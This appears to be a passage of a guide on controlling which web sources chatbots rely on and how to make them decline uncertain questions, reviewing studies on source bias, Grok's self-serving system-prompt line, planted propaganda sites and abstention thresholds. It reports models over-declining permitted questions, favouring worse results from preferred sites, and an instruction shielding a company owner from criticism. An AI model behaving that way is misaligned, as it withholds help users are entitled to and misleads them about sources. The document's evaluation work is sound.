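Models also have their own rankings of sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing, with each table attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, which is similar to the order many firms would choose.

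When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models reversed their original preference and chose it over the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When two users shared a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, so the repeated text mattered far more than the number of sources. Prompting the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate would also have worked in this simple setting. A firm that controls its own search can remove near copies from the results with the same fingerprint method that developers use on training data.

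Instructing models to drop a preference has had mixed results. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested which of three articles, from the left, centre and right, models chose for each of 3,855 news events. Hiding the publishers' names changed the choices substantially. Telling the models not to favour any publisher did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer in 48.4% of cases without an instruction to prioritise price and 70% with one. Models may be better at applying a stated criterion than at disregarding something they have seen.

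Newer models still strongly prefer some sources over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search for products, hotels and research papers. They then examined pairs of results in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements and the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, this fell to 2%. Unlike Khan and colleagues, they reduced the preference with a prompt, which countered the model's assumptions about a site. Supplying details missing from the listing also helped. The models were choosing between items rather than between true and false claims, but the results suggest that a firm's instruction about sources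 has to compete with preferences the model already has.

Since models judge sources better than they act on those judgements, a firm can separate the two steps. One model call rates each page without answering the customer. Ordinary software then discards the pages rated below a cut-off, and a second call writes the answer from the rest. This replaces an unreliable instruction with a filter, but the ratings will still contain mistakes, so somebody should check a sample of them.

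### What the model learned in training

Neither a filter nor an instruction about web pages removes what the model learned in pretraining. Ahdritz and Kleiman explain that developers pretrain models on a mix of documents from many sources, without labels showing where each came from. If a false claim about a drug appeared on a forum, in a newspaper and in a leaflet, all three changed the same weights. Training leaves no dependable record of which source the claim came from, so the model cannot reliably follow an instruction to ignore the forum. If a customer asks where the model learned something, it can name a plausible source, but that answer may be a hallucination too.

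Developers could attach web addresses to documents during pretraining, and researchers have tried this with small models.

The best-known instruction to ignore sources appeared in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 users noticed a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the line after users pointed it out.

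The line softened Grok's answer but did not keep Musk's name out of it. Asked to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X while the line was in place, Grok replied that it lacked the data to be definite but that Musk was "a notable contender", according to Euronews (2025). It also disclosed the instruction in the same conversation. After xAI removed the line, Grok answered "Elon Musk" outright. One archived conversation cannot show whether the first answer drew on training or on a page that Grok had just read. The instruction also put Musk's name next to "misinformation" at the start of every conversation.

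The wording had another fault. It excluded sources for what they concluded, so it applied equally to a careful study and an anonymous post.

### Sites planted for chatbots

Some publishers put false material online in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A search filter cannot remove planted documents from training data, which an earlier section covers, but a planted page can also mislead an assistant that finds it during a search.

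Researchers disagree about how well excluding unreliable sources works. According to a report cited in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), a well-funded Moscow-based news network has "infected" Western AI tools with Russian propaganda. A 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues, cited in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information rather than to manipulation.

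The experiments on models make both accounts plausible. One page may be enough to influence a model's answer when little else exists on the subject, as with the satirical article about rocks. A network can still gain from publishing the same story on many sites even when reliable pages exist, because models respond to repetition. Ferentinos and colleagues say models are vulnerable during breaking news, when hostile groups can publish a great deal before established outlets have reported anything.

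A firm should check whether good pages on the subject exist, because the remedies differ. If copies are crowding out good pages, the firm can block the network publishing the copies and remove duplicates. If there are no good pages, blocking leaves the model with no sources, and the assistant should decline to answer until a reliable source covers the subject.

Impersonation is a further risk. Khan and colleagues found that models treat a publisher's name and its web address much alike when the two look similar, and they warn that an attacker could exploit this with a deceptive address. The models can also fail to recognize a genuine source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Software that compares the exact address with a reviewed list avoids both mistakes.

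The firm can measure its own exposure by logging the pages its assistant retrieves and comparing them with published lists of planted sites. It should count how many queries retrieve such a site and how many answers repeat the site's claim as fact, and separately count answers that cite the site to debunk it. Some test questions should use the planted story's own wording, because distinctive phrases are the most likely to bring up its pages.

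### When a blocked page leaves a gap

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 10,000 queries, and 300 of them retrieve a false page. A blocklist removes the false page from 240 of these, but it also removes the only good source for 200 other queries, perhaps a patients' forum where a pharmacist explains how to clean an unusual inhaler. The other 9,500 queries are unaffected.

This simplified example assumes that the assistant repeats every false page it reads, answers correctly from every good one, and finds no other useful page for these 500 queries. Without the list, it gives 200 right answers and 300 wrong ones. With the list, 60 queries still retrieve a false page, and 440 retrieve nothing useful. The table compares declining those 440 queries with answering them from memory. A right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1 or 9 points, depending on the scoring rule.

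| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 200 | 300 | 0 | −100 | −2,500 |
| List, assistant declines | 0 | 60 | 440 | −60 | −540 |
| List, memory right 40% of the time | 176 | 324 | 0 | −148 | −2,740 |
| List, memory right 70% of the time | 308 | 192 | 0 | 116 | −1,420 |

If the assistant declines to answer, the list prevents 240 wrong answers but also 200 right ones. The list is a mistake if only accuracy matters. It becomes worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than 200/240, or about 0.83, times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is easily true of advice about medicines.

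If the assistant answers from memory, the list reduces wrong answers only when more than 200 of the 440 answers from memory are right, or about 45%. At 40%, customers receive 24 more false answers than before, even though the filter removed four-fifths of the false pages. At 70%, the list reduces wrong answers, and answering is better than declining with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, declining is still far better because the confidence threshold rises to 90%.

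Wang and colleagues note that models often fabricate answers from insufficient text, so a system that blocks sources also needs a rule for searches that return nothing useful.

Real results will often be better than those in the table, because a good page may remain after the false one is excluded. If that happens for 150 of the 240 queries and the assistant declines the other 90, it gives 150 right answers and 60 wrong ones and declines 290 queries in total. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score is then 90.

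The pharmacy can estimate all these numbers by running a sample of queries with and without the list and reading the answers that changed. It should look especially for good sources that the list blocked, since customers rarely complain about a page they never saw. If a poor site has one useful explanation, the pharmacy can keep the site blocked and write its own page on the subject.

### Who decides which sources count

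There is a good case for letting the firm choose the sources. Customers cannot review thousands of sites, and they expect somebody to have done so. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users, most of whom agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and said they would trust it less if it did not. The rating systems behind the study's score also broadly agree with one another, so reliability is more than a matter of taste. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest answering questions about current events from a set of trusted news outlets, ideally paid ones.

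Schuster and colleagues, however, argue that no ranking of sources is perfect in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that a marginalised person may be more credible than an official body on some matters. A single score per site is also crude. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com deserves more trust on drugs than on films. Ferentinos and colleagues themselves advise caution about interventions on political topics.

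A firm that chooses which sources to exclude may also have an interest in the outcome. A retailer, for example, could block a site that publishes bad reviews of its products. xAI had such an interest when Grok's instruction protected its owner. In July 2025, Fortune reported that Grok had new instructions to assume some media information was biased. Users complained that its answers had shifted to the political right.

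Khan and colleagues propose letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences. That seems right for news and shopping, where people reasonably want different things. It is a poor idea for the pharmacy, where a customer who distrusts regulators could exclude them as sources and get dosing advice from the forum instead.

Whoever decides, an exclusion should be based on a source's record, such as its expertise and how it handles corrections, and never on its conclusions. A second person should approve each change, which would probably have stopped the line in Grok's system prompt. The firm should also publish its list of blocked sources, because the list is stored in the search settings and customers can't find it by reading the system prompt. Users discovered Grok's instruction because xAI makes its system prompts public.

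## Telling a model to decline when it is uncertain

The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to instruct it to decline when it is unsure. Anthropic recommends giving Claude explicit permission to admit uncertainty, and says this can drastically reduce false information. In experiments, such instructions often change how many questions a model declines, but it is much less certain that the model declines the right questions, or as many as the deployer intended.

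### Four wordings

The bank in the earlier example wants its assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, because a wrong answer costs nine times as much as a right one saves. The bank could word this instruction in four ways.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | If you don't know, say "I don't know". |
| Order | Answer only if you are sure. |
| Threshold | Answer only if you are at least 90% likely to be right. |
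| Penalty | A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining earns 0. |

An instruction that permits a model to decline, or orders it to decline when uncertain, does not specify how confident it must be to answer. An instruction can specify this with a confidence threshold. If it instead states only the penalty for a wrong answer, the model must also work out the threshold.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared similar wordings on 500 short factual questions, using four small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training. The table shows the average share of questions the models declined.

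| Instruction | Declined |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know the answer | 55% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Abstain below 75%; abstaining scores 75% of a right answer (the basic rule) | 20% |
| The basic rule in fuller wording, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| Answer only above 75% confidence, because errors lose 3 points | 24% |
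| The basic rule, plus "Keep your reply to a few words" | 9% |
| The basic rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The last six instructions all set a threshold of 75%, but the share of questions declined ranged from 9% to 91%. A model that followed the instructions would have declined the same questions each time. Plain permission to decline, which contains no number, led to more declining than five of the six. Wordings that spelled out a short reply for declining tended to have the largest effect. The request for brevity halved the effect of the basic rule, even though it is unrelated to uncertainty.

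Declining more often is not necessarily better. When Moon made the models answer every question, they got about 47% right. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 9% of the questions and got about 84% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from about 47 to 8, and wrong answers fell from about 53 to between 1 and 2. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the result was only slightly better than declining every question.

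### What a model needs in order to obey

To follow a threshold, a model must estimate how likely its answer is to be right and decide whether to answer by comparing that estimate with the threshold. It must also treat declining as an available reply, and some of the wordings above apparently failed to make it do so.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. In the first round, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. In the second round, they added a fifth option for declining and told the models to use it if no answer was clearly correct.

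For all four models analysed (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model), confidence in the first round predicted whether the model would decline to answer in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had an effect about ten times as strong as the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

The researchers then changed Gemma's confidence directly. They compared the model's internal activity on questions it had answered with high and low confidence, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of these when pushed towards low confidence, 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence, and about 28% without intervention. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision. But the researchers had chosen the high- and low-confidence questions partly by how probable the decline option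 was, so the intervention may also have directly affected the model's tendency to decline.

The same instruction led models to decline at very different levels of confidence. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. For DeepSeek the figure was 74%, and for Gemma only 38%. Llama 3.1 70B declined 4% of the questions, so few that the researchers left it out. Replacing one model with another may therefore change the threshold for declining, even if the instructions stay the same.

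The instruction also reduced GPT-4o's right answers from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%. Losing 33.7 percentage points of right answers to avoid 22.9 points of wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Whether the decision follows the stated number

Kumaran and colleagues next told the models to decline when their confidence was below a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. All four models declined more as the threshold rose, but three of them did not decline at the stated level. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%, although it should have answered every question at that threshold. At the same confidence, Gemma declined half the time at a threshold of 54%, and DeepSeek came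 closest to following the instruction, at 76%.

According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in this study at a threshold of 10%. The formula that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's decisions similarly predicts that, at that threshold, the model would decline about half of the questions on which it was 60% confident. It should have answered every question, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. The prompt may have encouraged declining by describing it as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds better than giving no answer.

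Gemma at first had the opposite problem. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what a firm might achieve after trying 20 wordings, and the firm's first wording could do much worse.

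Moon's smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% should make models decline more often, but they declined 5.5 percentage points less often under the basic rule and 0.8 points less often with the "I abstain" line. The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. On average, they declined 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, and one model did this on 40% of the questions.

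These failures could mean that the models had no usable estimate of their confidence, so Moon supplied one. In the prompt, Moon showed a model its earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the threshold rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger open models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased how often they declined by only about 3 points.

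### Penalties change little

Responding to a stated penalty is harder for a model, and the results are worse. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test that states a penalty for wrong answers and lets the model answer or decline. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

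The models kept answering almost everything, even at a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, where they should have required 99% confidence. Their stated confidence hardly changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% at penalties of 10 or more. At those penalties a model should decline when its confidence is below about 91%, but GPT-5-nano's decisions were consistent with its stated confidence on only 19% of the questions. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

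Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency, 62%, but this is weak evidence of better judgement. Its stated confidence averaged 85% on questions it mostly got wrong, and a model whose stated confidence is always near 100% can be consistent by answering every question. When the researchers themselves applied the rule to the stated confidence, every model's score improved. All the scores on this exam were still below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

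Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that rewarding a model for declining influences it more than penalizing it for errors. They call the model they tested GPT-5 mini, but their appendix gives the identifier for GPT-5.5. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points should have stopped the model from answering when it was less than 99% confident, but 42.5% of its answers were wrong. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points lowered the share of wrong answers to 28.5%.

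If declining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, a model should never answer, but this one still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given. Moon's basic rule also rewards declining, and raising that reward had little effect, so mentioning a reward in the prompt may matter more than the size of the reward.

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A model's confidence influences which questions it declines, and the wording of the instruction strongly affects how many it declines. Including a number in the instruction, such as a confidence threshold, changes how often some models decline but not others. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models the most help, with a numbered option for declining and a step-by-step rule, and saw the clearest response. In RiskEval, the models had to work out the threshold from the penalty for a wrong answer.

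### Right answers lost

Zong and colleagues also counted how many of the questions a model declined under each prompt it would have answered correctly. They could do this because the model had to add its best guess whenever it declined. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects, and compared a plain question, a prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know", and their own prompt, I-CALM. I-CALM contains the points above, a request for the model's confidence, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

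| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, out of those answered | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 97% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 99.9% | 44% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 12% |
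| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 96% | 68% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 12% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 20% |

Telling the small Llama model that it could decline when it was uncertain made it useless, because it declined nearly everything. The same sentence worked reasonably well for Gemini. For GPT-5 mini, it removed most of the wrong answers but also half of the right ones.

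I-CALM struck a more even balance, but the models did not follow its scoring rule. The rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Yet no model got more than 68% of its answers right under this prompt. All three would have scored higher by declining every question, and GPT-5 mini would have scored higher under a prompt that simply permitted declining.

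Each part of the prompt affected how often GPT-5 mini answered. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions. This rose to 76% without the points and 68% without the principles, but fell to 25% without the request for a confidence figure. A deployer who adds such a request only to record the figure may therefore also change how often the assistant declines.

The models gave their best guess in the same reply as "I don't know", so they could decline and still answer. They might decline less often in a product where "I don't know" ends the reply. No prompt helped much on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions. Of the answers GPT-5 mini gave there, 87% were wrong under both the plain prompt and I-CALM.

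### An instruction combined with an enforced rule

In the experiments so far, the model had to judge its own knowledge. Declining when the supplied text lacks the answer is easier, because the model can check the text. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to do this with a rule that software enforces. The software scores how well three answers to a question agree, how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the combined score is too low.

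The test had 50 questions, 10 of them answerable. The other 40 came with no useful text, with two sources that contradicted each other, or with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each model answered wrongly or answered when it should have declined.

| Model | No measure | Instruction | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
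| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction did better than the rule, although each of the two GPT-4o models declined one answerable question. The rule blocked no answerable questions, but it missed 7 of the 10 contradictions for these two models because they consistently repeated the answer from one of the sources, which made it look well supported.

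The rule was more useful with the weakest model. In a second test of 100 questions with no supplied text, GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to decline on only 62, while the rule blocked all 100. That test favoured the rule, because any answer scores zero for overlap when there is no text. Both tests are small and use old models, and the instruction's perfect scores are unlikely to carry over to harder material. In the Twin Worlds experiment described earlier, GPT-5.1 answered most of the questions it should have declined, even when the prompt encouraged it to decline.

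### Whether newer models do better

Stronger models seem to respond more to a stated threshold. The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment declined more often as the threshold rose, though they still scored below zero at 75% and 90%. On a later version of the same test, SimpleQA, Moon found that the final versions of the four small open models did not decline detectably more often at 90% than at 75%.

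None of these experiments covers the models released in autumn 2026. Gemini 4 Argon's few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience suggest that it declines far more readily than the models in RiskEval, but that test does not vary the confidence threshold, so it does not show whether Argon would answer more questions if a deployer asked for 50% confidence, or fewer at 99%. A firm can test this on its own questions in an afternoon.

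### Testing an instruction

The bank should start by running its test questions with an instruction to answer every one and guess if unsure. This shows which questions the assistant can get right. It should then run the same questions with the new instruction at several thresholds, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and leave everything else unchanged. It should repeat these runs with at least one paraphrase of the new instruction.

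Suppose the assistant gets 240 of 400 questions right when it has to answer them all. The table shows invented results for two wordings, A and B. The last column gives the score at the penalty that matches each threshold, which is 1, 3 or 9 points per error.

| Wording and threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost | Answers that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 215 | 85 | 100 | 25 | 72% | 130 |
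| A, 75% | 212 | 78 | 110 | 28 | 73% | −22 |
| A, 90% | 209 | 75 | 116 | 31 | 74% | −466 |
| B, 50% | 210 | 70 | 120 | 30 | 75% | 140 |
| B, 75% | 180 | 36 | 184 | 60 | 83% | 72 |
| B, 90% | 114 | 6 | 280 | 126 | 95% | 60 |

The bank should plot each row as a point, with the share of questions declined on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that are correct on the vertical axis. The points for wording B move right and upwards as the threshold rises, as they should. Those for wording A almost coincide, so changing the threshold has little effect on the assistant. If the points moved right without rising, the assistant would be declining more questions but would be no better at choosing which ones to decline.

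The share of answers that are right should also be above the threshold, because otherwise the assistant would score at least as well by declining everything. Wording A passes this check only at 50%. Wording B passes at all three thresholds, but at 90% it loses 126 of the 240 right answers. The bank has to decide whether it can send that many more customers to its call centre. It also needs to test more questions before relying on the result, since 6 errors in 120 answers are consistent with a true error rate of 2% to 11%.

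The bank should next look for questions that the assistant declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. Some of these reversals happen by chance, so the bank should also run the assistant twice at the same threshold and count how many decisions change. If many more decisions reverse between thresholds than between identical runs, the assistant is not applying the threshold consistently.

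Evaluators also need to check how the test counts declined questions. In Moon's study, more than a third of the replies that amounted to declining under the basic rule did not do so in their first sentence. A program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" agreed with the human labels on 84% of a random sample of replies, compared with 97% for a language model that read the whole reply.

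The bank should treat the number in the instruction as a setting to adjust. If it needs answers that are right 90% of the time, and asking for 97% produces them, it can ask for 97%. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or any other part of the instructions. If no wording reaches the required accuracy without losing too many right answers, the bank needs separate software to apply the threshold, or a model trained to decline.

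## Estimating confidence outside the model and choosing a threshold

If no instruction makes the bank's assistant decline at the right level, the bank can move that decision outside the model. In selective answering, the model answers every question, and separate software gives each answer a confidence score and withholds any that score below a threshold. The customer sees either the answer or an offer to speak to a colleague.

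When confidence is estimated outside the model, the bank can change the threshold at any time and set different thresholds for two products that share a model. It needs a score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and enough labelled questions to estimate how often answers with a given score are right.

### Turning scores into decisions

Raw confidence scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found average confidence of 74–97% in open-weight models whose error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on the task. The bank should therefore run its labelled questions (say, 1,000) through the model, sort the answers into bands by score and count the right answers in each band.

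| Confidence band | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest) | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| C | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| D (lowest) | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The bank can now work out what each threshold would do, using the same scoring as before with penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

| Bands answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
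|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 785 | 215 | 0 | 570 | 140 | −1,150 |
| A, B and C | 755 | 145 | 30 | 610 | 320 | −550 |
| A and B | 635 | 65 | 150 | 570 | 440 | 50 |
| A only | 475 | 25 | 310 | 450 | 400 | 250 |

The best choice changes with the penalty, matching the thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% that these penalties imply. With a penalty of 3, band B is worth answering because its right answers gain 160 points and its errors lose 120. Answering band C would gain 120 points and lose 240.

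The threshold has to apply to the least confident answers that the bank releases, because a target for all the answers together can be met even when some of them lower the score. If the bank wants 90% of its answers to be right, bands A and B together meet the target, with 635 right out of 700, because band A's accuracy raises the average. But only 80% of the answers in band B are right, and with a penalty of 9 they lower the bank's score by 200 points.

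The bands also need enough questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error for band B is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so its true share of right answers could be just below 75%. The bank should check the chosen threshold on its reserved questions.

### Where the score comes from

The available signals differ in what they cost and in how much access to the model they require.

| Signal | Extra work per question | Access needed |
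|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Probabilities from the provider |
| Stated confidence | A few more words | Any model |
| Probability of "True" | One short call | Probabilities from the provider |
| Agreement among samples | Several more answers, often ten | Any model |
| Semantic entropy | The same, plus comparisons of meaning | Any model |
| Probe | Almost none once trained | The model's internal activity, and labelled answers |

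**Token probabilities.** The software can average the log probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. This average measures confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. For example, a model may give nearly all its probability to answers saying that Slovenia adopted the euro in 2007, but split it between "2007" and "January 2007". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, warn that the probability of a whole answer is a weaker indicator of correctness when the answer is longer.

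**Stated confidence.** The software can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the models in the RiskEval experiment often stated high confidence in wrong answers. The software can also show the model its own answer in a fresh prompt, ask whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the replies "True" and "False".

**Agreement among samples.** The software can turn the two-answer consistency check described earlier into a score by drawing more samples and counting how many match. Kotte compared six scores on eight datasets, and agreement ranked answers best on seven of them.

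**Semantic entropy.** A simple program would count "2007" and "on 1 January 2007" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the samples by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised model can judge. If *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose seven of ten sampled answers give 2007, in various wordings, as the year Slovenia adopted the euro, two give 2004 and one gives 2009. The entropy is then 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The software withholds the answer when the entropy is too high.

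The method depends on good grouping. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can change with the order in which software compares the samples. To save money, some systems turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the lists are. Li and Du warn that these systems can rate two contradictory statements as similar because they concern the same subject. A bank's software should compare dates and amounts exactly, since £4,150 and £4,750 may otherwise end up in one group.

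A **probe** is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained a probe on the model's activity at the end of thousands of answers, each labelled right or wrong. The probe then estimated the probability that a new answer was right. Other probes predict whether repeated samples would disagree, so the samples don't have to be generated. A firm that uses a closed model through its provider's interface usually cannot train either kind.

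If a reasoning model's reasoning is visible, its wording offers another signal of uncertainty. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stops the model when these phrases become unusually frequent. The method is meant for questions that lack necessary information, and it needs no access to probabilities or internal activity.

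A test at BNY, a US bank, suggests that firms should not choose a signal by reputation. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 methods on seven datasets, including handwritten cheques and financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one only 48–62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A score based on how much token probabilities varied across the sampled answers did so 56–81% of the time, even though the provider's interface returned only one candidate for each token.

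A classifier that combined both kinds of signal was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons across four models, and came close in most of the others. However, no dataset had more than 200 questions, and the leading method never clearly beat all the others. The classifier also needs labelled examples from the firm's own work. A bank could reasonably test token probabilities, agreement and a combination of the two on its own questions, then keep the cheapest one that ranks the answers well.

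### Comparing methods at equal coverage

A method can look better at avoiding errors only because it declines more often. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%) but also fewer right ones (about 5%, compared with 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

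Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. If a model trained to abstain answers 60% of the questions, they set the competing system's threshold so that it also answers 60%, then compare the error rates among the answers. This is a fair test of how well each system selects which questions to answer, and a bank can use it to compare two suppliers.

They also separate two ways in which a method can lower the error rate. Let *c* be the coverage and *r*₀ the error rate if the original model answered everything. Let *g* be the net number of wrong answers that training has turned into right ones, divided by the number of answers given, and *d* the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. The error rate among the answers is then

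*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *g* − *d*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

In the bank's example, answering bands A and B gives a coverage of 0.7. The software leaves the answers unchanged, so *g* is 0, and 150 of the 300 declined questions would have produced errors, so *d* is 0.5. The formula gives 0.307 − 0.214, or 9.3%, which matches 65 errors in 700 answers. A better score that raised *d* to 0.6 would cut the errors to 35 without declining any more questions.

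The researchers applied this to TruthRL, which trains a model to decline, on three open-weight models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The equivalent figure for selective answering was 59.5% with token probabilities, 74.8% with the probability of "True" and 84.6% with semantic entropy. With semantic entropy, software outside the model was as good at choosing what to decline as a model trained to do so. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because its training had also improved its answers.

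This suggested training a model only to answer correctly and using a separate score to decide when to decline. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with TruthRL and two other training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, using the same starting models and data for all four. The table shows the average error rate among the answers given. Coverage is equal within each row but differs between rows.

| Method compared | Model trained to decline | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
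|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL is small. The new approach won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and it was slightly worse on the other two models. Its clearer benefit is that the firm can use the separate score to choose any coverage. The three versions of TruthRL had different rewards for declining, yet their coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

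Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals less useful, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, while a new probe trained on the updated model remained much more useful. A firm that changes its model should therefore recalculate the scores and thresholds and retrain any probe. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short questions from memory, so their error rates are weak evidence of how leading products perform, but the case for equal coverage does not depend on those rates.

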